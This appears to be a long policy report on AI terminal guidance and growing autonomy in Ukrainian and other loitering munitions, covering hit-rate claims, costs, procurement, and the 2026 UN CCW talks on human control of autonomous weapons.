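An FPV pilot steers the drone by hand until impact, but the radio link tends to fail just when corrections matter most. Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot may see a tank clearly until the last seconds and then lose the picture. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, as commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that Ukrainian jamming often interfered with Ukrainian drones too.

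The link can also fail without a jammer. A drone that dives at a target behind a hill or a row of buildings loses radio line of sight to its pilot. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres, so the pilot is aiming at where the truck used to be. Software on the drone avoids all these problems because it uses the camera and doesn't need the radio for the final approach.

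### From lock to impact

Drone manufacturers described the VGI-9 to CSIS as one of the most widely used guidance systems. Before each mission the pilot enters a PIN code, so that Russian soldiers who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. The pilot then flies manually towards the target area. If jamming starts, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot finds a target on the video and switches on the lock, the software flies the rest of the attack. As long as the link works, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for example towards thinner armour.

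A module from the Kyiv company The Fourth Law works in much the same way. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm tracked the truck, another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. The company's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Le Monde report.

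Under the US definitions, a drone with such a module is semi-autonomous, like the Switchblade. If the link fails right after the drone locks onto a target 500 metres away, nobody can call it off during the remaining 18 seconds or so of flight at 100 km/h.

### Where the lock fails

A tracker that stores a patch of pixels can lose a vehicle when its appearance changes, for instance in shadow. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, said in Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that his newer software recognises the target itself as it passes through shadows or treelines. This should make the lock more reliable, but it also lets the software pick up a similar vehicle after losing the first one, as the hypothetical munition did when it switched trucks in the discussion of the Pentagon's directive.

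A common complaint is that the modules struggle with moving targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade whose unit had tested AI targeting, called it "still raw, unfinished tech" and said it had trouble with vehicles on uneven ground. But CSIS reports that the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h. Both accounts could be true, since a truck is much easier to follow on a smooth road than across a bumpy field.

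Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it mistook puddles with a metallic shine for vehicles. He found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. Cheap cameras also make targets harder to recognize, because a distant vehicle may be only a few pixels wide.

Even a good lock is fairly imprecise. Operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it.

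### A cheap part for other companies' drones

Azhnyuk, previously known for the pet-camera company Petcube, set up The Fourth Law in late 2023. The Fourth Law sells modules to drone makers, who build them into their own models, and has also sold them directly to frontline units. According to RBC-Ukraine, one unit ordered the first batch of TFL-1s after a demonstration, despite early scepticism.

CSIS puts the price of the company's module at $50 to $100, and the Kyiv Independent later put it at about $70. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, estimated that installing a simple AI targeting system cost about $150 per drone. The company says the TFL-1 adds about 10% to the price of a drone (Stanislavova, 2026, *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge*). A $70 module would add 10% to the price of a $700 drone and 14% to the price of a $500 one.

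Complete drones vary much more in price. The Vyriy-10-TFL-1, a daytime FPV drone with the module, costs 18,500 hryvnias, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* gives 48,000 hryvnias for the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, which has the module and a thermal camera. The camera probably accounts for most of the difference, so adding night vision costs far more than adding terminal guidance.

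The number of drones with such guidance is uncertain. CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year. In December 2026 The Fourth Law merged with its sister company Odd Systems, which makes drone cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two companies' products are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from over 200 manufacturers, and that more than 70 military units use the autonomy systems. But the drone figure covers both cameras and guidance modules, and cameras alone could account for most of it, since Odd Systems had made hundreds of thousands of thermal cameras by then.

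### Who measured the hit rates

The published hit rates all come from people who make or use the modules:

| Hit rate without guidance | Hit rate with guidance | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 70–80% | Soldiers and company staff interviewed by CSIS |
| 20% | 80% | Azhnyuk, on preliminary results from one brigade |
| Not given | Two to four times as high | The Fourth Law, for the TFL-1 |
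| Not given | 10 hits in the first 10 launches | Test data for the TFL-1, reported by Le Monde |

CSIS's range is the best of these because several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on it. It is still an estimate from interviews, though, and some of the interviewees had modules to sell. None of the figures shows which targets the pilots chose. If pilots reserved their guided drones for parked vehicles in open ground, the hit rate would rise even if the module did very little. They may just as easily have reserved them for the most heavily jammed areas, in which case the figures understate the benefit.

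The ten test hits add little evidence. A drone with a true hit rate of 75% would score ten out of ten in about one in 18 tests, and hitting targets is easier on a test range than at the front. The starting rate may also have fallen since CSIS did its interviews. Makarchuk said in 2025 that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing.

### What a higher hit rate is worth

If each drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance. At 15%, roughly the middle of CSIS's range without guidance, a unit needs about 6.7 drones per hit. At 75%, it needs about 1.3. This is consistent with interviewees' accounts that one or two drones could now do what had taken eight or nine.

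For a rough price, Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes the Vyriy 15 as a $500-class drone with AI terminal guidance. Suppose that a drone costs $500 without a module and that the module costs $70:

| Pilot and equipment | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no module | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Ordinary pilot, module that doubles the hit rate | 30% | 3.3 | $1,900 |
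| Ordinary pilot, module at CSIS's midpoint | 75% | 1.3 | $760 |
| Very skilled pilot, no module | 50% | 2.0 | $1,000 |
| Very skilled pilot, module at CSIS's midpoint | 75% | 1.3 | $760 |

The module raises the price of each drone by 14%, so it pays for itself if the hit rate also rises by 14%, from 15% to about 17%. At Makarchuk's figure of $150, the hit rate would have to reach 19.5%. At the lower price, a commander who doubts nearly all the advertised claims can still justify buying the module if it turns one more attack in every fifty into a hit. The commander can make this calculation without deciding how much of an attack software should carry out.

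The calculation probably understates the savings because it leaves out the pilots. CSIS found that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while flying an FPV drone well by hand takes many hours of practice. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russian forces hunt drone crews, so fewer launches per hit also mean less risk for the crew. But the calculation treats each attempt as independent, and a net or hidden trench that defeats the first drone will probably defeat the next five.

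Customers stopped buying the modules when they performed poorly. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the developer Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine saw the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. A company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, soldiers set them up badly, and the drones missed. Some pilots decided that they might as well buy another drone instead of a more expensive add-on.

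### A cable instead of software

Jamming gave both armies a reason to change their drones, but they could do so without adding autonomy. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can watch the target and abort until impact, although the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, judged fibre optics "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which he said often failed in unusual situations.

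*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This makes it harder to interpret the Kyiv Independent's description of AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. AI may be standard on new radio-controlled models, but a large share of the drones that soldiers fly are controlled by cable and have little need for it.

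### From following a target to finding one

The companies planned further steps from the start. Azhnyuk described five stages to CSIS: terminal guidance, automatic bombing, automatic detection of targets, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Eventually, the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map. His company introduced its bombing module, the TFL-2, in 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. In Azhnyuk's earlier description to CSIS, the pilot still chooses the target, the computer times the drop, and the pilot flies the drone home.

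By late 2024 some drones could detect targets. The developer ZIR had a kit that recognised vehicles and infantry and locked on to them from about a kilometre away. CSIS puts the maximum lock range of such systems at 2 km in good conditions. A longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone reaches the jammer, but it also lengthens the part of the attack that nobody may be able to stop. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 72 seconds to reach its target from 2 km, compared with 18 seconds from 500 metres. ZIR's list of recognisable objects includes civilian cars and minivans, which could help a drone avoid those vehicles or attack them, depending on its instructions.

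In a 2025 test, the US company Shield AI and the Ukrainian firm Iron Belly tried another way to extend the range. A reconnaissance drone photographed a practice target from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the same target. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. This method lets a person choose a specific vehicle a hundred kilometres away, so extending the range doesn't require letting software choose the target.

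Interceptors, drones that ram or blow up other drones in the air, followed in 2026. The Ukrainian company F-Drones has fitted terminal guidance to its LITAVR interceptors since March of that year without raising the price of 83,000 hryvnias, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. The software highlights a target up to 2 km away, the operator confirms it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies at the target. The operator can still control the thrust and detonate the warhead. Interception is one of the easier tasks in which to give software a larger role. A Shahed drone carries no crew, and civilian aircraft haven't flown over Ukraine since 2022, so there is much less to mistake for a target than on a road.

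Also in March 2026, soldiers of Volkov's brigade, Khartiia, said they were using Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The drones can recognise a target, lock on to it and attack with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is no longer possible to stop development", 2026).

The largest step came with "middle strike" drones, which attack supply routes, depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front. The Defence Ministry describes how they work in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (June 2026). An operator first flies the drone to a chosen grid square. Onboard software then works out the drone's position by comparing roads and rivers with satellite images, looks for military equipment, puts a tracking marker on what it recognises,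 and steers the dive.

In this account, software places the target marker that an FPV pilot would place by hand, and no operator approves it. If crews use the drones this way, the drones are autonomous weapons under the US definition, because the operator has selected only an area. The ministry says the software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface and heat. Russian crews have begun painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse it. Much of the land within 200 km of the front is occupied Ukrainian territory, where civilians also drive trucks.

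### Search and strike by late 2026

By one account, Ukraine first used such drones much earlier. In June 2026 the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that in a mid-2024 test, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. The drones had no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, as quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

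If true, this happened about two years before the Russian drone strike on Zaporizhzhia. But UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed". He spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. He also supplies drone technology, so he had some reason to make the result sound impressive. However, the result he described is modest for ten drones. Small Wars Journal reported in June that he is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step.

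In the spring of 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that weapons combining navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot didn't exist yet. One of them, a National Guard drone developer who goes by "Walrus", partly disagreed, saying both sides already had the capability but didn't use it widely. He expected more of it within 18 months. The Cipher Brief also describes full autonomy as rare and says Ukrainian forces use autonomy mostly for guidance and navigation.

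Ordinary FPV drones had changed less. In July 2026 the state approved the drone maker TAF Industries' Kolibri 10 Advance, which has the TFL-1 built in. DroneXL (2026) classes it as "Level 1", meaning that a human picks every target, and Stanislavova described the pilot's role the same way in December. Search and strike without an operator had therefore gone furthest in small tests and, if the ministry's description is complete, in middle-strike drones, but had not become the normal way to use an FPV drone.

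### What the state buys, shares and forbids

The Ukrainian state didn't design most of these modules, but it made them easy to buy, mainly through codification, which enters a product in the military's supply catalogue under NATO standards. The TFL-1 passed joint tests with the National Defence University before codification, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian developer of AI solutions for FPV drones codified its products*. It is unclear whether those tests included the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of parties such as Ukraine.

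Manufacturers can list codified products on the state platforms DOT-Chain and Brave1 Market, where units order drones with "e-points" that they earn for confirmed strikes. A unit that hits more often can therefore buy more equipment, which strengthens the incentive to choose guided drones. Brave1 has made autonomous interceptors one of its priorities for 2026.

The state also supplies training data, which small companies would struggle to collect. Avengers, a volunteer team that became part of the Defence Ministry, built a collection of labelled battlefield images, which UNITED24 Media puts at "millions" of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Approved companies train their software on it inside a protected system. The team keeps separate images for testing, such as camouflaged tanks or tanks under anti-drone nets, so that developers can't score well just by memorising the training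 images.

In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, offered this kind of data to companies in allied countries as well. *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models*, a news report reposted by jb42frabel (2026), quotes him as saying that Ukraine had to "outperform Russia in every technological cycle". Some of the videos show attacks on people. The report notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross opposes automated targeting without human oversight.

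Ukraine's government supports military AI more than it regulates it. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* says the government "refused to regulate military AI" so that developers could respond quickly to needs at the front. At the time of CSIS's later interviews, Ukrainian law did not define autonomy or autonomous weapons, and soldiers often called any unmanned system "autonomous". The general law of war still applies. Geneva Call's guidelines, *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), base their rules for drone operations on the Geneva Conventions and a 2017 order of Ukraine's Defence Ministry.

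UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the prohibition is part of operating rules rather than a general policy. The word "interception" may mean that the verification requirement covers only air defence. If it also covers middle-strike drones, a person has to approve the software's marker, a step the ministry left out of its public description. If it doesn't, those drones may be operating under no specific rule on target selection.

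Ukraine seems to keep tighter control over the drones it uses for long-range strikes into Russia. The Kyiv Independent saw "no chance" of Ukraine letting these drones choose their own targets soon, because they spend too long flying over Russian cities. DroneXL also says Ukraine deliberately leaves the choice of targets to people.

Some scholars doubt that verification does much in practice. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) declares the requirement for human approval of every lethal engagement "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. It proposes holding commanders responsible for choosing the software and for marking on a map where it may operate. This proposal resembles the ministry's account of middle strikes.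 But "dead" is an exaggeration, because FPV pilots still mark their targets by hand.

### Those who want full autonomy and those who fly the drones

Officials who want more autonomy usually point first to the shortage of soldiers. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agreed that machines should replace people in direct combat, although this was not in any written strategy. Many still wanted a person to decide whether to attack. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's new AI centre, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that AI was "about our survival", but he thought fully integrating it might take several years. Makarchuk expected a front line where pilots have no connection to their drones. Zaluzhnyi predicted that by his 2027 deadline people would also be partly or fully removed from the decision to attack.

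Azhnyuk thinks full autonomy could multiply the strength of Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100", but he admits that so far it is feasible only in one-off demonstrations and that mass use is not close. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, said his firm wasn't pursuing full autonomy. He pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years and enormous resources on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

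Soldiers mostly disagree about whether the equipment works. Bohdan and Volkov found it unready in 2025. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose pilots in the 58th Brigade had used the TFL-1 since March of that year, called it "a system that really works", according to dev.ua. His praise appeared alongside a company statement about investment, so it deserves some caution. He was also describing an easier task, because the TFL-1 follows a vehicle that a pilot has already found, while part of Volkov's complaint was about software that has to tell a vehicle from a puddle.

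Better cameras and more training data should reduce such mistakes, and the Khartiia Brigade's move to the Bumblebee suggests that units will accept software that recognises targets once it works well enough. Training the software to distinguish lawful targets will be harder. Bondar told Kyiv Independent that the software still couldn't tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. Commanders can therefore lawfully use a drone that searches for people only when they are confident that everyone in the area is an enemy fighter.

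## Governments asked to decide: purchases in Europe and talks at the United Nations

Ukraine's commanders choose their drones while under attack, with little time to debate human control. Governments at peace have more time for that debate, and they had several occasions for it in 2026. The German parliament voted on loitering munitions, British officials reportedly reconsidered who must choose targets, and a drone that chose its own targets was tested in Sweden. In Geneva, states spent the last year of a three-year mandate arguing over what human control of a weapon should mean.

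### Germany, Britain and Sweden

The German defence ministry needs approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it signs any contract worth more than €25 million. Elected politicians therefore see large orders for loitering munitions, such as the one parliament approved in 2026, while they can still stop them.

Such a vote is mainly about money, and it decides how much control humans keep only if its conditions cover targeting. A spending ceiling, for example, would not change the operator's role. A condition that no version of the software may attack without an operator's approval would keep a person in charge of each attack, unless the committee later changed it.

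Because the threshold is based on a contract's cost, it can also miss changes made after the purchase. An update that lets a munition choose between two trucks may cost very little, or be free under a maintenance agreement. Unless the committee has asked to be told about new targeting functions, the ministry has no budgetary reason to consult it again.

Britain's published policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. According to press reports in 2026, officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. If the reports are right, officials were discussing a question that nobody seems to have put to the makers of the Molniya. The government might be able to drop the requirement without changing the 2022 wording, because "involvement" could mean drawing a search area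 or approving a list of target types rather than choosing each target.

In the Swedish test, reported in September 2026, a person drew an area and the drone picked its own target inside it. The boundary controls only where the drone may attack, so its value as a safeguard depends on how well the person knows what is in the area and how long that knowledge stays accurate. A car at 50 km/h would cross an area 2 km wide in under two and a half minutes, so a drone that searches there for half an hour may encounter many vehicles that weren't there when the person drew the boundary.

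A boundary is also only as accurate as the drone's navigation. If jamming puts the drone's estimated position 300 metres too far west, the drone will search an area 300 metres east of the intended one, and the person who drew the boundary will see no change on the map.

### Legal weapons reviews

Before buying a new weapon, a state that is party to Additional Protocol I must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the protocol imposes this duty, which also applies when a state studies, develops or adopts a new weapon. A SIPRI event note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify the human role, conduct legal reviews and seek assurance that the weapon meets their requirements.

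Article 36 doesn't define "new" or mention software. In a 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross extends the duty to review to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons that change after passing a review. On this reading, a state doesn't have to review a fix for a frozen screen, but it must review a function that lets a munition attack a second truck. Retraining is harder to classify, because a recogniser trained on new images has the same function as before but may accept vehicles it used to ignore. Lawyers can review retraining of this kind only if an engineer recognises it as a change and tells them.

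More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but by most published counts, no more than about 20 are known to review new weapons. Sweden has done so since 1974, before the Protocol existed. Other states may conduct reviews quietly, since they don't have to publish the results or even say that they have a procedure. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether most buyers of loitering munitions had a lawyer review the first version, let alone later updates.

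### Thirteen years of talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began the next year, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, has held the discussions. The group decides by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto.

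In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, reproduced by SIPRI, which affirm that international law applies to these weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group went further in its 2023 report and said that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. The group had therefore written down the main ideas for controlling a search-and-strike drone before Ukraine or Russia is reported to have used one.

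From 2024 the group worked on a single draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a human sets its target parameters. The description would therefore cover a drone that searches for trucks inside a drawn area, and the Harpy with its list of frequencies.

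The draft's central requirement is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase almost as flexible as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in US policy. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, discusses human control as a norm that is still forming, and notes that the group's earlier principles referred instead to the quality of "human-machine interaction". A state can accept any of these terms without changing how its crews work.

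The measures listed under the requirement are more concrete:

- Commanders should be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, which includes limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks it may make by itself.
- The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person, for example by learning during the flight.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should have a mechanism that destroys or disables it.
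- It should stay within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

Most of these are worded as things that states "should" do. The draft's outright prohibitions mostly cover uses that the law of war already forbids, such as attacks on civilians. A limit on the number of attacks would barely constrain a single loitering munition, which can attack only once, but it would constrain a swarm or a drone that drops several bombs.

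### Proposals from the Red Cross and from Bode and Watts

ICRC (2026), a working paper that the Red Cross published three days before the group's last session, is about the elements it considers critical for a binding treaty. The organisation had set out its basic position in 2021. Bode and Watts reached similar conclusions from their study of loitering munitions. Both proposals are stricter than the draft:

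| | Red Cross position of 2021 | Bode and Watts | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People as targets | Ban | Ban on target descriptions that represent people | No specific ban |
| Objects as targets | Limits, such as only objects that are military by nature | Only objects that are military by nature | Only military objects |
| Time and area | Limits on both | Limits on both | Limits on both, and a defined perimeter |
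| Civilians nearby | Limits, such as use only where none are present | No use in populated areas | Measures to reduce the likelihood of harm |
| Unpredictable software | Ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict | Ban on machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions | No significant change to the mission without a person |

The draft, which says "military", would let software attack a bus carrying soldiers if it could somehow determine who was on board. The stricter wording, "military by nature", would not let software choose a bus as a target at all.

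Bode and Watts's proposed ban on machine learning would have the widest effect on weapons already in use. It would cover even recognition software that only draws a box for an operator to confirm, because identifying targets is a targeting function. They also want states to keep the present standard, under which a person directly assesses each target. The Red Cross would allow some machine selection, but only where the commander can foresee the result. Its approach could allow an interceptor that attacks Shahed drones over empty country, while a literal ban on machine learning would forbid it if its recogniser had been trained on example images. This counts against the broader ban, since such an interceptor poses fairly little danger to civilians.

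The Red Cross and the draft both tie these limits to what a commander can foresee in a particular attack, rather than setting a number of minutes or square kilometres. That is sensible, because ten minutes over a motorway may be riskier than several hours over open sea, but it leaves each army to judge whether its own attacks comply.

Such rules can also start from the software's criteria. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by Article 36, an advocacy group named after the treaty article, defines a "target profile" as the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. For a Harpy, the profile is a list of frequencies, and for a recogniser, it is whatever the software learned to accept from its training images. Rules about profiles have an advantage when weapons change gradually, because an update that widens the match from one truck to any similar truck changes the profile, whatever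 the manufacturer calls the update.

### What the September report kept and lost

The group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, at the end of a session that began on 31 August. The official date is 4 September, the last day of the session. That afternoon, the chair had suggested stopping the clock.

Paragraph 25 of the report covers any weapon capable of finding, choosing and attacking a target with deadly results without its operator taking part in those steps. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls this text a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the parts of the weapon to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not integrated with it, since the battery can fire without the data.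 Sari argues that under the looser wording, sensors and software that merely could contribute to an attack might count as parts of an autonomous weapon, and might then need an Article 36 review. The chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

Other changes weakened the report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

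The removal of "design and development" matters most for latent capability. The December draft required states to take its rules into account when designing and developing a weapon as well as when using it. A rule that covers only use lets a manufacturer build the search-and-strike function, install it and leave it off. The rule then first applies when the army switches the function on, which is when outsiders are least able to see what the army does.

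Even so, the report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement. Russia, the United States and China did not block it. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

### The Review Conference in November

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for a week in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account's judgements are partisan, but the account describes the sequence of drafts in specific terms.

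Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions, and by about two on Saturday morning the text called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts of this wording. By half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

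The conference therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without saying whether the instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026.

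Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to address it outside the CCW. A treaty made there would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind Russia and the United States only if they joined. Otherwise, it could influence them only through allies, export customers and public pressure.

### Why some states oppose binding rules

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting the week after the group adopted its report. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate said that existing humanitarian law fully covers weapons that use AI and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. The delegate added that such weapons could reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should decide what form it takes. Under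 that condition, Russia could say that people exercised control over a V2U without a modem when they planned its flight.

The United States also argues that existing law suffices, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. It gave a more detailed position in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the expert group that treats cases where the operator has not chosen a specific target or group as a separate use of autonomy. The statement asks when a commander may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective, and proposes that the group elaborate on precautions that states already take. The US government thus recognised that these cases are difficult and preferred to handle them through shared practice.

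Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, set out its position hours before the September report passed. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I and did not want the report to create duties it had never accepted, such as legal reviews. It said references to human control should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also did not want the report to affect legitimate research and industry or impose any obligation to share source code or training data.

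China, by contrast, says it supports a ban, but on a very narrow class of weapons. A 2022 Chinese working paper, described in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, sets five conditions that a weapon must meet to be banned: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, can't be terminated, is indiscriminate, and evolves beyond human control. A V2U with no link may meet the first three, but it would remain lawful under this test as long as its software didn't change by itself.

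Opponents of a treaty are right that the law of war already applies and forbids commanders to launch a weapon that can't be aimed at a lawful target. The dispute is about who decides when a given drone fits that description. Austria warned the same preparatory meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A treaty would narrow the range of permissible interpretations, though it wouldn't make violations easier to detect from wreckage. Its main benefit would probably come before weapons are used, by influencing the requirements that ministries write into contracts and the functions that manufacturers expect to be able to sell.

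### Partial steps toward an autonomous weapon

The moment when software selects a target is central to both the UN text and US policy. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) examines this concept in detail. But the text and the policy treat a weapon's purpose differently. US policy considers what people intend the weapon to do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said before the September adoption that paragraph 25 does not depend on what a weapon was designed for: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them.

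In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" must be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of objects from which the software picks does not qualify. Nobody objected to this reading when the chair invited comments, but it was late in a long session, so the silence is weak evidence of agreement.

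Applied to the steps by which a loitering munition gains autonomy, the adopted description gives these results:

| Step | Does the UN description cover it? |
|---|---|
| Flies and navigates by itself | No |
| Finishes the dive on a marked target after the link fails | No, because a person chose the target |
| Proposes targets that an operator must confirm | Not if the confirmation is a fixed part of the weapon; arguable if someone can switch it off |
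| Loses a marked truck and attacks a similar one | Probably, if the software can do this, even if nobody intended it |
| Searches a drawn area for a class of target | Yes |

The word "capable" therefore covers the tracker that switches trucks, and perhaps the munition whose last safeguard is a setting, which a test of intention would not. Its scope is unclear. A drone that needs one changed line of code could count as capable, but so could almost any drone with a camera and a good enough computer. Negotiators would have to specify whether capability means the software as delivered, the software with every mode enabled, or anything the hardware could run.

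The December draft would have states review modifications only if they are made to "existing LAWS" and significantly affect targeting or the weapon's expected effects. A semi-autonomous munition that gains one function a year is outside that clause until it meets the description of an autonomous weapon. The duty to review a new weapon might then apply, if someone notices that the old product has become a new weapon. US policy is stronger here because it expressly covers modifications that turn another kind of weapon into an autonomous one.

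The description also barely addresses the operator's shrinking role. A soldier who confirms twenty boxes a minute still intervenes in each attack, so the description does not cover the weapon. The draft includes a measure to reduce automation bias, but it applies to autonomous weapons, and the soldiers most exposed to that bias are those who must still click to approve each attack. There is a similar gap for software that recommends targets to headquarters staff. SIPRI observed that an earlier rolling text would not cover such decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Under Sari's reading of "operating together", the description could cover some of them, but only when they feed a weapon that can attack without an operator.

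## What the weapon cases share, and whether anyone decided

Autonomy creep is the idea that weapons gained autonomy in small steps and that nobody treated those steps as a question of human control. The cases mostly support the first claim. The second has some support in the cases from Ukraine and perhaps Russia, but it is wrong about US policy as a whole.

### Ten changes compared

The table applies the five questions to ten changes in loitering munitions and related drones. Two of the changes, to the Harop and the Geran, gave people more control.

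| Weapon and change | Who made it | Reason | Rule | Public sign of a decision about human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (1989): finds, selects and strikes radars | IAI | Destroy radars whose exact position is unknown | Israel is outside Additional Protocol I | None, though autonomous attack was the point of the product |
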